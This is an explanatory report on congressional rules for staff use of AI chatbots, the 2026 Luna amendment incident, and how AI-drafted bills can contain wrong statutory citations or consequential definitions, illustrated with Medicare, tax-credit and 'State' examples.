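Most people have to rely on secondhand accounts of the House AI policy. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reported in 2026 that neither chamber makes its AI policies public. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* relied on the POPVOX Foundation's review of the House policy. By that account, staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions, but they need a manager's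 approval for more ambitious uses, such as letters to constituents or a member's talking points.

The Washington Post obtained internal policies from both chambers and reported four things that House staff may not do:

- put sensitive material, such as information about constituents, into a chatbot
- generate deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people
- use AI to make personnel decisions
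- use AI to finalise legislation

Staff can propose new uses, which the House assesses by risk. In its final report on AI for the 118th Congress, the Committee on House Administration promised to review the whole policy at least once a year because it expected the technology to change quickly.

The House has approved four chatbots: Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. POPVOX's Aubrey Wilson gave this list to Tews (2026) in an interview for *Can Congress Use AI?*. Wilson explained that the IT offices avoid telling staff exactly how to use the tools so that each member can decide. Some members have banned AI in their offices altogether. An office that wants Copilot is supposed to have its own written policy first, but the Post could not find out how many offices have one.

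It is also unclear whether an unpublished bill counts as sensitive. In early guidance, the House Digital Service told staff not to share draft legislation with AI tools, according to *Unleashing Efficiency*, a guide to AI for congressional staff. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template the POPVOX Foundation offers to offices, also lists unpublished draft legislation among the material to keep out of chatbots. In an office that adopted this template, a staffer would break the rules by pasting a half-finished bill into Claude to improve it, but might not by asking Claude to write a new bill from a single sentence.

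### What the ban on finalising legislation covers

The Post summarises the rule as letting a machine help write a bill but not be "the last hand on it". A draft sent to the office is not final, since an attorney still has to work on it. A staffer could ask Claude for a bill to help volunteer fire departments, forward all twelve pages unread, and still comply with the rule as the Post describes it, because the attorneys provide the human involvement the policy requires.

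The rule matters more for text that gets no legal review, either because the member introduces it directly or because it goes through the office on the formatting-only track. Someone in the member's office then has to do the final check. None of the published accounts explains how thorough that check must be. One reading might be enough, or the policy might require checking every citation. A staffer with no legal training could read a wrong definition several times without noticing the error.

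HITPOL 8 applies only to people who use the House's systems, so a lobbying firm or charity can write its draft with any tool. The POPVOX newsletter Keeping Pace reported that neither chamber had approved internal use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Lobbyists and advocacy organisations were already using agents in their dealings with Congress.

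### Who has to disclose the use of AI

The House came closest to a disclosure rule in spring 2024. That March, the Committee on House Administration held a private roundtable on how much authority the House might give to AI. The Legislative Counsel took part, along with other House officials and four outside experts. The committee then published five general principles for AI in the House (Committee on House Administration, 2024). The one on transparency called for "considerations for disclosing when AI has contributed to legislative drafting", but did not specify who should tell whom, or when.

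The committee attached a footnote to that sentence disclosing that people wrote the early drafts of the report, used an AI tool partway through to help make the text clearer and shorter, and then reviewed and approved the result. A staffer could email the drafting attorneys a similar note in under a minute.

HITPOL 8 followed six months later, and no published account of it mentions a duty to tell the office about AI use. The policy isn't public, so it could contain one. But the Post's reporters had copies of internal policies and wrote specifically about AI in legislative work, so they would probably have mentioned such a duty.

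An earlier reporting requirement had already ended for some users. In June 2023 the House gave 200 staffers licences for an AI tool in exchange for information about how they used it, and collected more than 200 examples. By early 2024 the Chief Administrative Officer was paying for some offices' ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, and the users had to report on their use. In February 2024 the officer stopped paying and left offices to buy their own subscriptions. According to the committee's report, the hope was that people would use ChatGPT more if they no longer had to report on it.

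The main law for outside groups is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It requires registered lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing their clients, the issues they worked on, the chambers they contacted, approximately how much money was involved and, where practicable, the specific bills. They don't have to attach any text they gave to a congressional office, or disclose that they wrote it or whether they used a chatbot. If a patients' charity gave a staffer a complete bill on Medicare coverage for a blood test, its report could truthfully list "Medicare coverage of diagnostic tests" and a bill number. A reader couldn't tell from this whether the charity had written the whole bill or only asked for a meeting.

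The law exempts organisations that spend little on lobbying, so many small groups don't have to register. It also counts someone as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, including preparation. A chatbot that cuts a week of drafting to an afternoon could therefore help keep a group below the threshold.

### The Luna amendment

In June 2026 a staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, accidentally disclosed the use of Claude. Luna had proposed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The amendment would have required the Secretary of Defense to designate the department's activities at the southwest land border as a named operation.

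Members had until 18 June to submit amendments. The House Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments the House can debate, lists them in a public table in *H.R. 8800* (2026), with a short summary of each. The summaries don't come from the drafting attorneys. The committee described them in a document on the previous year's defence bill as "derived from information provided by sponsors".

Luna's summary began with a few words that made no sense, followed by "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)", the time 11:25 AM, four question marks and "Claude responded:". The description of the amendment came next. The Advocate reported that the Washington Post's John Hudson shared a screenshot on 24 June and joked that Luna had used Claude to write the amendment but forgotten to hide the evidence. Someone soon corrected the summary.

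The words before the time were probably the end of the staffer's request to Claude. Other summaries in the table also use "Identical to", so the staffer may have given Claude an example of the usual format. If so, the staffer was asking for a finished summary in House style, which is much more than a spelling check.

Luna first responded on X, "Not a shocker. Most staff use it," and added that she had told her staff to double-check their work. She later edited the post to say that AI had checked only the summary's spelling and grammar, according to *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI* (Griffing, 2026). The same day, she told a reporter that submitting AI-written legislation was "not legal". In another post, quoted in The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*, she claimed that nobody ever drafts legislation with AI. Several of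 these statements were wrong or doubtful.

| Luna's statement | What else is known |
|---|---|
| Staff used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar | The words after "Claude responded:" are themselves a summary, and Luna also joked about her staff having Claude summarise |
| "NO legislation is ever drafted with AI" | Ted Lieu introduced a resolution by ChatGPT in 2023, and an aide told the Post he writes amendments with Copilot |
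| All House bill text comes from the drafting office, which can't use AI | Members can introduce text from anyone, and the office was already evaluating Copilot |
| It is "not legal" to submit AI-written legislation | The Post found nothing illegal about it and no House rule against it |
| "There's nothing illegal about him doing a summary" | This appears to be correct |

Luna made the last of these statements to the Post, some time after the others. She also told the Post that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that she prefers Grok. Grok was not on the list of House-approved tools that Wilson gave in June. Luna did not say whether her own staff use Grok for official work.

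The staffer doesn't seem to have broken any rule. The House had approved Claude, the summary contained nothing about constituents, and the ban on finalising legislation didn't apply to a summary. The Post also concluded that House rules would have let the staffer use AI to write legislative material. But a public summary is not internal work, so the staffer might have needed a manager's approval, and nobody has reported whether the staffer had it.

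The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-misses involving AI, recorded the case as *Incident 1641* (2026). The entry repeats Luna's position that Claude wrote the summary and not the amendment. The screenshot doesn't fully support The New Republic's headline or Hudson's joke. Nobody has published evidence that AI wrote the amendment, but the screenshot doesn't rule it out. If the staffer had deleted one line before submitting the summary, nobody outside the office would have known that Claude was involved.

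### Why staff keep quiet

Other staffers could easily conclude from the Luna case that they should remove traces of AI more carefully, since the staffer involved got into trouble for leaving a trace of Claude, while using Claude for the summary was apparently fine. Staff seldom mention their own use of AI, according to one who spoke to Politico, and the Post's interviews suggest why. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, uses Claude to find reporters' contact details but won't use it for anything in Fields's name, which she called "a bit of a gray area". Another press secretary, a Republican, caught an assistant using AI against the office's policy, and the two had what she called "a very robust conversation". A staffer in an office like that would be admitting to breaking the rules by labelling a draft as AI-written.

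Many staff also don't know the rules. Most of those the Post asked said they didn't, including one Republican aide who has Claude manage his office's communications budget. Training might help. The Chief Administrative Officer planned a House AI Center of Excellence in 2024 to coordinate this work, but according to Wilson, it was still operating without its own staff or funding in March 2026.

A House staffer who breaks the rules can lose access to AI tools, be suspended or fired, or even face a fine or imprisonment. Nobody the Post asked knew of a case in which a staffer had been penalized, and the Chief Administrative Officer's spokesperson would not comment on possible enforcement. The House largely depends on staff to report their colleagues or themselves. Someone who isn't sure of the rules is therefore safer keeping quiet, because admitting to AI use carries a small risk of trouble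 and brings no obvious reward.

Staff who don't mention AI are not always withholding it deliberately. A staffer who forwards the charity's bill may not know how the charity wrote it. What counts as using AI is also getting harder to define. When the Committee on House Administration surveyed its software suppliers in 2023, it found that they were adding AI features to programs the House already used, so staff could use AI without opening a chatbot. Hardly any staffer would think to tell the drafting attorneys that they had accepted a word processor's suggestion for the second half of a sentence.

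Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has set firmer rules for her own office. Her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches. They must take AI training, and they may not upload personal information about Slotkin or her constituents. The office also does unannounced spot checks. She told the Post she didn't want to ban the newest tools, but "didn't want absolute schlock showing up in my memos".

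The spot checks most clearly set this policy apart from the House's, which relies on people to report themselves. They could also make staff more open with Slotkin, because everyone knows which uses she accepts. But the policy, as the Post describes it, doesn't require staff to tell the Senate's drafting attorneys about AI use, so a bill from her office could still arrive without a label.

### Whether the attorneys need to know

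The strongest reason to tell the attorneys that AI drafted a bill is that it would help them work out what the member has decided. Suppose a bill on volunteer fire departments excludes any department that pays its members a stipend. If a staffer wrote that definition, it may reflect a promise to someone or a limit on cost, and the attorney should be careful about changing it. If Claude made it up, nobody may be attached to it. An attorney who knew Claude had written the draft would ask the staffer about the definition early on, and might suggest starting again from the member's idea.

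Disclosure would also let the office count AI-drafted requests, and the attorneys' duty of confidentiality would spare staffers any public embarrassment.

The opposing view is that the attorneys should judge the text and ignore where it came from. They have to check citations and definitions no matter who wrote them, and lobbyists' drafts have long contained choices that no member made. Representative Torres's point about responsibility applies equally to lobbyists' drafts and AI drafts. A label could also be unfair to a staffer who used a chatbot for a first draft and then spent two days correcting it. If attorneys treated labelled drafts as suspect, fewer people would label them.

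This is a good argument against a public label, but a weaker one against telling the attorneys privately. A bare statement that "AI was used" would tell them little, and might soon be true of almost every draft. Knowing what the staffer asked the chatbot for, and which parts of the answer someone had deliberately kept, would be more useful. A staffer could provide that by pasting the original request into the email. The same information would help with a lobbyist's draft, so the office could ask for it without singling out AI.

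### The Senate and the next Congress

The Senate's rules leave much the same gap. In 2023 the Senate allowed staff to use three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. According to FedScoop, a framework from October 2025 separates non-sensitive data from official Senate data, and in 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, but not Claude, for official data. The notice to staff suggested using Copilot for "drafting and editing documents", among other routine work. FedScoop's account mentions no duty to disclose AI use to the Senate's own drafting office. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, September 2026) reported that Senate offices could use chatbots but still had no access to the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety.

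The REAL Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The act probably wouldn't cover a draft bill sent to the office in a private email, because that isn't a publication.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public change to HITPOL 8 since Politico's report in August, and no published proposal to make staff label AI-drafted text. The House will adopt new rules when the next Congress opens in January 2027, and members could add a labelling requirement then. The last rules package, in January 2025, encouraged the House to keep bringing AI into its work. The House could also add a disclosure requirement to HITPOL 8 at one of the policy's yearly reviews.

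## Wrong citations to existing law

A bill that changes existing law has to identify the provision it changes and the words to remove. If it cites the wrong provision or misquotes the words, the change may fail or may alter something else. Ari Hershowitz, the lawyer and technologist who spoke to Politico, called incorrect references to statutes "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system", according to The Next Web. People made these mistakes long before chatbots, and Congress has several ways of catching them, but some kinds are much easier to catch than others.

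### How a bill amends a law

The amending instruction is the part of a bill that orders a change to existing law. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Manual on Drafting Style* (1995) gives the pattern "Section 12 of the ABC Act is amended by striking 'XX' and inserting 'YY'." The manual assumes that this kind of amendment takes effect automatically once the bill becomes law, with no official to correct it first. An amendment to a bill still before a committee can be less exact because it is an order to the clerks, and the drafter can tell them to renumber the later sections to match.

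An instruction identifies its target by its place in a standard hierarchy. A section divides into subsections, marked (a), then paragraphs (1), subparagraphs (A), clauses (i) and subclauses (I). Section 503(b)(2)(A)(i) of an Act is a clause four levels below the section. Some older laws use other names. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for example, calls its (a) units paragraphs, and according to the manual, using the modern names there may confuse readers.

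When a bill amends an existing law, the new text goes inside quotation marks and becomes part of that law, so the drafter has to write it as if it were already there. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's drafting guide explains that "this Act" means the law being amended when it appears inside the quotation marks, and the bill itself when it appears outside them. A drafter who forgets this can write a clear sentence that refers to the wrong law.

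A bill can also replace a whole provision with a new version, using the words "amended to read as follows". This is easier to read, but it hides what has changed and re-enacts all the words that stay the same. It seems especially risky with a chatbot, which might write out the provision from memory and leave out a sentence that Congress added last year. The bill would then repeal that sentence without mentioning it. Because the bill doesn't quote the existing text, there would be no misquotation to alert a reader.

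### Amending the Code or the Act behind it

A new federal law first appears as a "slip law", a separate official printing, and later in the *Statutes at Large*, which collects laws in the order Congress passed them. Nobody updates either version when a later law changes the text. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, a separate House office, maintains the United States Code, which arranges the permanent laws by subject and includes later changes.

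The Code is convenient, but most of it is not the law itself. The reason goes back to 1874, when Congress restated its laws in a single collection, repealed the originals and then found numerous errors in the restatement. In the 1920s the House passed another version that would have repealed the underlying laws, but the Senate objected. They compromised in 1926 on a Code that courts would presume correct unless someone showed that the original law read differently. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the House committee responsible, told readers to scrutinize and test the Code because it was "only presumed to be the law."

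Since 1947, Congress has been enacting titles of the US Code as laws in their own right, one at a time, and repealing the Acts they replace. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Positive Law Codification* (2026), a January slide deck, counts 27 of these positive-law titles among the 54, but they hold only about 25 percent of the Code's content.

A bill can amend a positive-law title directly, with a phrase like "section 32901 of title 49, United States Code". For everything else, it has to amend the underlying Act, usually by its short title, and the drafter normally adds the Code citation in brackets to help readers find the provision. Half the titles are positive law, but a drafter can't tell which ones from their numbers alone. The Law Revision Counsel's website marks them with an asterisk.

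### An illustrative Medicare amendment

Suppose the patients' charity that wants Medicare to pay for a blood test asks a chatbot to write the bill. Section 1861 of the Social Security Act defines many of Medicare's terms, and its subsection (s) lists medical services that Medicare can cover. The Code prints section 1861 as section 1395x of title 42, which collects many separate Acts on public health and welfare. *Positive Law Codification*, a web page by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, uses title 42 as its standard example of a title that Congress has not enacted.

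A correct instruction would begin "Section 1861(s)(2) of the Social Security Act (42 U.S.C. 1395x(s)(2)) is amended". A chatbot may instead write "Section 1395x of title 42, United States Code, is amended". The mistake in this invented example is easy to make because the same form would be correct for title 49.

An attorney would understand what the charity meant and could correct the opening words in seconds. The text that follows may take longer, because the Code's editors change some of an Act's wording when they move it into the Code. They call these changes "translations", according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*. The first few lines of the Medicare definitions, which govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* reproduces from the official Code, have a different section number from the Act and contain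 two translations:

| | Social Security Act | United States Code |
|---|---|---|
| Section number | 1861 | 1395x |
| Opening words | "For purposes of this title" | "For purposes of this subchapter" |
| A reference to the rules on nursing facilities | "section 1819(a)(1)" | "section 1395i–3(a)(1) of this title" |

The word "title" causes the most trouble. In the Act, "this title" means title XVIII, the part of the Social Security Act that created Medicare. In the Code, it means all of title 42. If the charity's bill inserts the Code's phrase "section 1395i–3 of this title" into the Act, the phrase refers to a section that title XVIII doesn't contain.

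Congress could end this problem by enacting title 42, but that doesn't appear to be close. The Law Revision Counsel doesn't list the title among its current projects. According to its slides, it tends to start with areas of law that are "relatively uncontroversial or 'quiet'", and few people would describe Medicare, which is in title 42, that way.

### What a wrong citation does to the law

When Congress passes an amendment that can't be carried out exactly as written, the Code's editors write a note, so there is a record of what happens to wrong citations. CustomsMobile, a commercial site that republishes the Code, includes the notes for section 1395x. The mistakes below date from 2022 or earlier, so people almost certainly made them all.

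Read literally, a bill that amends a nonexistent provision changes nothing. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 ordered a change throughout "subtitle 1" of title XX of the Social Security Act, but that title's subtitles have letters. The editors made the change in subtitle A "to reflect the probable intent of Congress". A 2022 law amended "Section 1861(s)(2)(B)" without naming any Act, and the editors applied it to the Social Security Act for the same reason. They could guess in both cases because there was one obvious candidate. If a chatbot invented a section that resembled no nearby provision, the editors might have no basis for a guess.

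A citation to the wrong provision is more dangerous, because the amendment may take effect there. Section 401 of the Social Security Act, which opens the part on welfare grants to states, appears in the Code as section 601 of title 42. Section 401 of title 42 deals with the Social Security trust funds. A drafter who wrote "section 401 of title 42" but meant section 401 of the Act would therefore amend a different programme.

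The damage from a wrong citation also depends on the instruction. An instruction to strike certain words will usually fail visibly if it cites the wrong section, because the words aren't there, but an instruction to add something at the end will fit almost anywhere. Section 1861 of the Social Security Act contains definitions, and section 1862 lists things that Medicare does not pay for. If the charity's bill cited 1862 instead of 1861, it could add the blood test to the exclusions, and no editor could safely assume that Congress had meant the opposite.

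Provisions also move or disappear. One paragraph of the Medicare definitions still refers to a clause that Congress repealed in 1989, and another refers to a clause that Congress renumbered in 2016. These old references are mostly a nuisance for readers, who can find an explanation in the notes. The problem is more serious when a bill amends a renumbered provision by its old number and Congress has since given that number to something else, because the instruction then points to the wrong provision. The Code number doesn't reliably reveal the change, because the editors often keep it when Congress renumbers the Act. For example, section 413 of a 1974 law became section 416 in 1988 but is still section 5183 of title 42.

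The editors of the US Code also sometimes move provisions within it without changing the Acts. The Congressional Research Service's *From Slip Law to United States Code* (2026) describes how part of the Higher Education Act moved from title 42 to title 20. A bill that cites the Act correctly still works after such a move, even if the Code citation in brackets is out of date. Updating the old references can take years. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Editorial Reclassification* records that the office sent Congress a bill to update references to provisions in title 2 in March 2015, and related bills were still on its list in the 119th Congress.

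An instruction can also name the right provision but misquote it. The 2022 law added a subparagraph that ended in a semicolon, but another part of the same law ordered the replacement of the full stop at the end of that subparagraph. The editors replaced the semicolon. In 2010 they had to deal with an order to insert words before a semicolon "at the end" of a provision that ended with "; and". What Congress wanted was clear in both cases. If a chatbot misquoted half a sentence, the editors would have to decide which words Congress meant to remove, and they might conclude that they couldn't carry out the amendment.

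### Why chatbots get citations wrong

A chatbot that doesn't look anything up predicts a section number as it predicts any other text, without checking it against a list of valid sections. The wrong Medicare instruction combines two usages that are correct in their own contexts and probably very common in the model's training data. Courts, agencies and websites often cite Medicare provisions by their Code numbers, and bills often amend a numbered section of a title of the United States Code.

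The numbers are also easy to confuse. The Code's sections on Medicare include 1395w–151, 1395x, 1395y, 1395cc and 1395ww, so a small change can turn one real section into another. The Law Revision Counsel itself describes numbers like "300ff-111" as cumbersome. Section 1861 has so many subsections that their lettering reached (mmm) in 2022. In most laws "(ii)" marks a clause, but in section 1861 it also marks the subsection that defines qualified psychologist services. People have trouble with these labels too. A 2016 amendment refers to "subsection (iii)(i)" but should probably read "(iii)(1)", since the units directly below subsection (iii) have ordinary numbers.

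A model may also cite outdated text, because it is trained on many versions of the same provision, including slip laws that nobody updates, past editions of the Code and web pages that quote either. It is also trained on bills that never passed. If ten failed bills proposed a new subparagraph (KK), a model could easily cite it as existing law. Laws enacted after the training data was collected are missing from it.

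Search should help a lot with invented and repealed provisions, since the chatbot can open and check the section. It helps less with quotation, because the copy that is easiest to find may be the wrong one. The Code has current text, but for title 42 it also has the editors' translations, and a chatbot that copies them exactly will misquote the Act. The slip law has the Act's own wording, but only as Congress originally passed it.

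For Medicare, the user should attach a statute compilation, which is the text of an Act with all its later amendments worked in. The drafting attorneys maintain these compilations for laws outside the positive-law titles, and the Government Publishing Office publishes some of them online. The office's guide calls access to one "an enormous drafting aid" for people, and the same is surely true for chatbots. A staffer who attached the compilation of the Social Security Act and told the chatbot to quote only from it would remove the main cause of misquotation. The chatbot could still copy text incorrectly, and testing would show how often current ones do.

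Even with a copy of the law attached, a chatbot may still miss provisions that need to change. When Congress extended Medicare coverage to marriage and family therapists in 2022, it added their services to the list in section 1861(s)(2) and defined them in a new subsection. It also had to insert them into existing provisions on rural health clinics and hospice care. A bill that made only the first two changes would have had no wrong citations, but it would have left therapists out of those two settings. To avoid such gaps, someone has to search the rest of the law for places that mention similar professions. A chatbot given the whole Act might do this well if asked, but a staffer who doesn't know about the problem is unlikely to ask.

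### Who would catch the mistakes

A drafting attorney reviewing the bill would probably catch most wrong citations. The attorneys know their areas of law and have the compilations, and the Comparative Print Suite returns an error when it can't confidently place a change, so invented provisions and misquoted words should rarely get through. But text that bypasses the office, or goes through it on the formatting-only track, doesn't get this review.

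The next check comes if a committee approves the bill and reports it to the House. A House rule requires the committee's report to show how the bill would change existing law, with deletions and insertions in different typefaces. People in Congress call this comparison a "Ramseyer", after C. William Ramseyer of Iowa, who proposed the requirement in 1929. Whoever prepares it has to apply each of the bill's instructions to the current law, so an instruction that doesn't fit becomes obvious. The office's 1995 manual mentions a federal agency whose draft began "The United States Code is amended", and notes that this wording would have caused "substantial Ramseyer problems".

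A Ramseyer can also expose a citation to the wrong provision, but only if someone reads and understands it. It would show the blood test in the list of Medicare's exclusions, where a committee lawyer might well notice the mistake. The committee's report can't show the effect of an amendment offered later on the House floor.

The Law Revision Counsel's attorneys read every bill from start to finish after both chambers have passed it. Seven attorneys maintain the Code, and each two-year Congress produces between 5,000 and 8,500 pages of new law, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *An Inside Look at the United States Code* (2025). They usually decide where a bill's provisions belong in the Code before it has a public law number, but Congress has already settled the text, so they can't rewrite it. They reproduce spelling and punctuation errors exactly, with a footnote where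 needed, so Medicare's definition of a hospital still contains a sentence that ends with two full stops.

The editors' guesses about "probable intent" do not have the force of law. If Congress hasn't enacted a title of the Code, the original Act prevails over it, so a company or patient who would benefit from a literal reading can argue for it in court. Only Congress can settle the matter for certain, by passing a correction, which it does from time to time. A 2003 Medicare law supplied a missing bracket in section 1861, removed an extra comma and replaced an outdated name for a type of hospital.

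Hershowitz is therefore right about the danger but probably overstates the numbers. If AI put 2,000 wrong citations into the laws of a single Congress, about one every two and a half to four pages would have to get past all of these checks. Hershowitz gave no period, and thousands of errors would be much easier to believe over several decades, or across federal and state law together. Even then, calling them "guaranteed" would be fair only if nobody checked the citations.

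The comparison with software bugs is also imperfect, because a computer may stop at a missing bracket, whereas an editor or judge can ask what Congress meant. The notes to section 1395x show that this often works. It works least well when the mistaken text still makes sense, as when a late amendment adds a real service to an existing list in the wrong section. A chatbot can make that kind of mistake as easily as any other, and the attorneys are the people best able to recognise it, if the draft reaches them in time.

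## Wrong terms and definitions, and what they do once enacted

A bill can cite every provision correctly and still send money to the wrong people. Wade Ballou, the former Legislative Counsel, told Politico that AI would miss details such as whether help should come as a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant" (quoted by TaxProf Blog). A person who works with the office described to Politico a bill that defines "State" as the 50 states only. According to The Next Web, such a definition can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

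### What $1,000 of help is worth

Suppose a member wants to help volunteer firefighters each buy $1,000 of protective gear. Two of the volunteers are single; one earns $70,000 a year and the other earns $15,000. For 2026, according to the IRS (2025), a single person can subtract a standard deduction of $16,100 from their income and pays 22 percent on taxable income between $50,400 and $105,700. The first volunteer has $53,900 of taxable income, which reaches the 22 percent bracket. The second has none and owes no income tax.

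A tax credit reduces the tax owed. A deduction reduces taxable income, so its value depends on the taxpayer's rate, as the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax credits and how do they differ from tax deductions?* explains. An exclusion leaves a particular payment out of taxable income. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Individual Income Tax Terms* gives employer contributions for health care as one example. A grant is a direct payment. The exclusion example below assumes that the fire department already pays each volunteer $1,000 for gear and that the bill makes this payment tax-free. The figures include only federal income tax.

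| Form of help | Worth to the $70,000 earner | Worth to the $15,000 earner | What it needs in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable credit | $1,000 | $1,000 | Words making it refundable, and an appropriation for the refunds |
| Nonrefundable credit | $1,000 | $0 | A rule in the tax code, which the IRS runs |
| Deduction | $220 | $0 | A rule on whether people who take the standard deduction can claim it |
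| Exclusion | $220 | $0 | Someone who already makes the payment |
| Tax-free grant | $1,000 | $1,000 | An agency, an appropriation and an exemption from tax |
| Taxable grant | $780 | $1,000 | An agency and an appropriation |

A nonrefundable credit can only reduce a tax bill to zero, so if the bill left out the words that make the credit refundable, the lower-paid volunteer would lose the whole $1,000. Refundable credits tend to cost the government more, however, according to the Tax Foundation's *Tax Credit*. Deductions favour people with high incomes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Tax Exemptions, Deductions, and Credits* calculates that a $2,000 deduction saves someone in the top bracket up to $740 and someone with no taxable income nothing. If the bill created an itemised deduction, which people claim instead of the standard one, the $70,000 earner would not get the $220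 shown in the table without other large expenses to deduct.

A refundable credit also needs an appropriation. The Treasury pays tax refunds from a permanent appropriation in title 31 of the U.S. Code. It covers refunds up to a person's tax liability. Beyond that, it covers only certain older credits and a list of newer ones, most of them identified by section number. Congress therefore has to add a new refundable credit to the list. In 2010 it did so for the health insurance credit in section 36B of the tax code, by inserting "36B," after "36A,". A chatbot could write a good refundable credit for firefighters without amending title 31. The $15,000 earner would then have a right to $1,000, but the Treasury would have no clear source of money to pay it.

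A grant needs an agency to run it, rules for applying, and money that usually comes from a yearly appropriations bill. Many bills include an "authorization of appropriations", which, despite its name, doesn't provide the money. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel explains in its drafting guide that a bill requiring an agency to do something already authorises unlimited spending on it, so the only reason to add an authorisation is to limit the amount or the years. The Office advises drafters not to write "such sums as may be necessary" without naming any years, because the phrase then limits nothing. The phrase is common in old bills, so chatbots probably reproduce it often.

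The source of the money matters most when Congress fails to pass its yearly funding bills on time. The IRS lost its annual funding from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019, but according to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the money for refunds was unaffected because its appropriation is permanent. A grant programme that depends on yearly funding might have had to stop.

The sums change again if the help is for fire departments rather than individual firefighters. Most volunteer departments are charities or part of a local government and generally pay no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit or deduction would be worth nothing to them, though a bill offering one could still look professional.

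Ballou's prediction is too strong if it means that chatbots can't distinguish these forms of help, since any guide to income tax explains the difference. More likely, a staffer will ask for "a tax credit for volunteer firefighters" because the phrase is familiar, and the chatbot will write one without asking about people who owe no tax, a question a drafting attorney would probably raise.

### Who counts as a State

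Federal law has no general definition of "State". The Dictionary Act, the first few sections of the United States Code, defines some common words for all federal laws. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion 2022), a Congressional Research Service guide, lists these words, which include "person", "vessel" and "county" but not "State". Drafters therefore have to define "State" in each law, and their definitions differ.

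The definition of "State" varies across the U.S. Code. In the chapter on an association of state societies (*36 U.S.C. § 150501*), it includes the District of Columbia. In another chapter of Title 36, on an association of former members of Congress (*36 U.S.C. § 70301*), it also includes the territories and possessions. The election law in *52 U.S.C. § 21141* names the District, Puerto Rico, Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands, but not the Northern Mariana Islands. A chatbot trained on all of these definitions can't determine which one a member wants unless someone specifies it.

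The verb in a definition also matters, because the office uses "means" when the definition is complete and "includes" when it leaves room for more. The Northern Mariana Islands could argue that they belong under the election law because it says "includes". If a bill says that "State" means each of the 50 states, the places it leaves out can't make that argument.

Under such a definition, a programme that pays states to re-equip fire departments would exclude the District of Columbia and all five inhabited territories, including Puerto Rico, which has more than three million people. A fire department on a reservation might still get money through the surrounding state, but the tribal government couldn't apply for itself.

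Adding tribes to the definition of "State" may not work either. If the bill divides money by population, the formula might count people on reservations twice. If it requires every "State" to pass a law or contribute matching funds, the sponsor has to decide whether that makes sense for a small tribe. A separate provision for tribes may be better, but someone then has to choose the tribes' share of the money.

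In 2021 Stacey Plaskett, who represents the US Virgin Islands in the House, proposed *H.R. 1423*, which would have made "State" include every territory in any federal law that didn't exclude them. The bill would have helped with careless definitions that use "includes", but a definition limited to the 50 states might still have counted as an exclusion. It didn't mention the District of Columbia or tribes.

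### Definitions that conflict

Suppose a fire safety law already defines "State" to include the District and the territories, and a bill adds a grant programme to that law. If the bill doesn't define the word, the existing definition applies, and the District and the territories are eligible along with the 50 states. If a chatbot drafting the bill adds "In this section, the term 'State' means each of the 50 States", the District and the territories are excluded from the new grants but remain eligible for the law's existing ones.

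The worst version begins "In this Act", which inside the quotation marks refers to the whole fire safety law. The new definition would then apply to every programme in that law and contradict the existing definition. An agency would have to decide which definition governs, and the District might have to defend its right to grants it had received for years. A reader checking only the new programme would probably miss the conflict.

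A drafter can also rely on a definition that doesn't apply to the section being drafted. Killion describes a 2002 case about the word "bank" in the tax code. One section defined it, but only "for purposes of sections 582 and 584", and a federal appeals court refused to apply the definition to section 956. Checking only that the tax code contained a definition would not have revealed the problem.

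### Why these mistakes are hard to see

An attorney can catch a false citation by looking it up, but can't tell from the draft alone whether a definition that covers only the 50 states is a mistake. Such a definition is legally valid, and a member might leave out the territories to save money or because another programme already covers them. To recognise a mistake, the attorney has to know what the member intended. The other checks on a bill, the Comparative Print Suite and the committee's comparison with existing law, show what the words would change but not whether anyone meant to change it.

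A complete draft can also make people less likely to ask who qualifies, because a tidy list of definitions suggests that someone has already decided.

Human drafters also make policy choices for members, but the drafters who chose Ward Hussey's three-wall test knew they were making one and could defend it to the committee. When a chatbot supplies a definition that the staffer doesn't read closely, the bill may contain a policy choice that no one involved knows about.

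### The retail glitch

The tax law that Congress passed in December 2017 contained a mistake that became known as the retail glitch. A business that refurbishes a shop normally has to deduct the cost over a period set by the tax code. The law merged separate categories for leased premises, restaurants and shops into one, called qualified improvement property. The Congressional Research Service (2019) found that the conference report, which explained the final compromise between the two chambers, included a general 15-year period for this property, but the law itself never assigned one.

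The default depreciation period of 39 years therefore applied. This also disqualified the property from the law's most generous provision, which let businesses deduct the full cost of many investments in the first year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *‘Retail glitch fix’ gets guidance* (2020). A restaurant company that spent $390,000 on new interiors should have been able to deduct all of it immediately, but it could deduct only about $10,000 a year. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, its first-year tax saving fell from $81,900 to about $2,100, and it would have to wait decades to get the rest.

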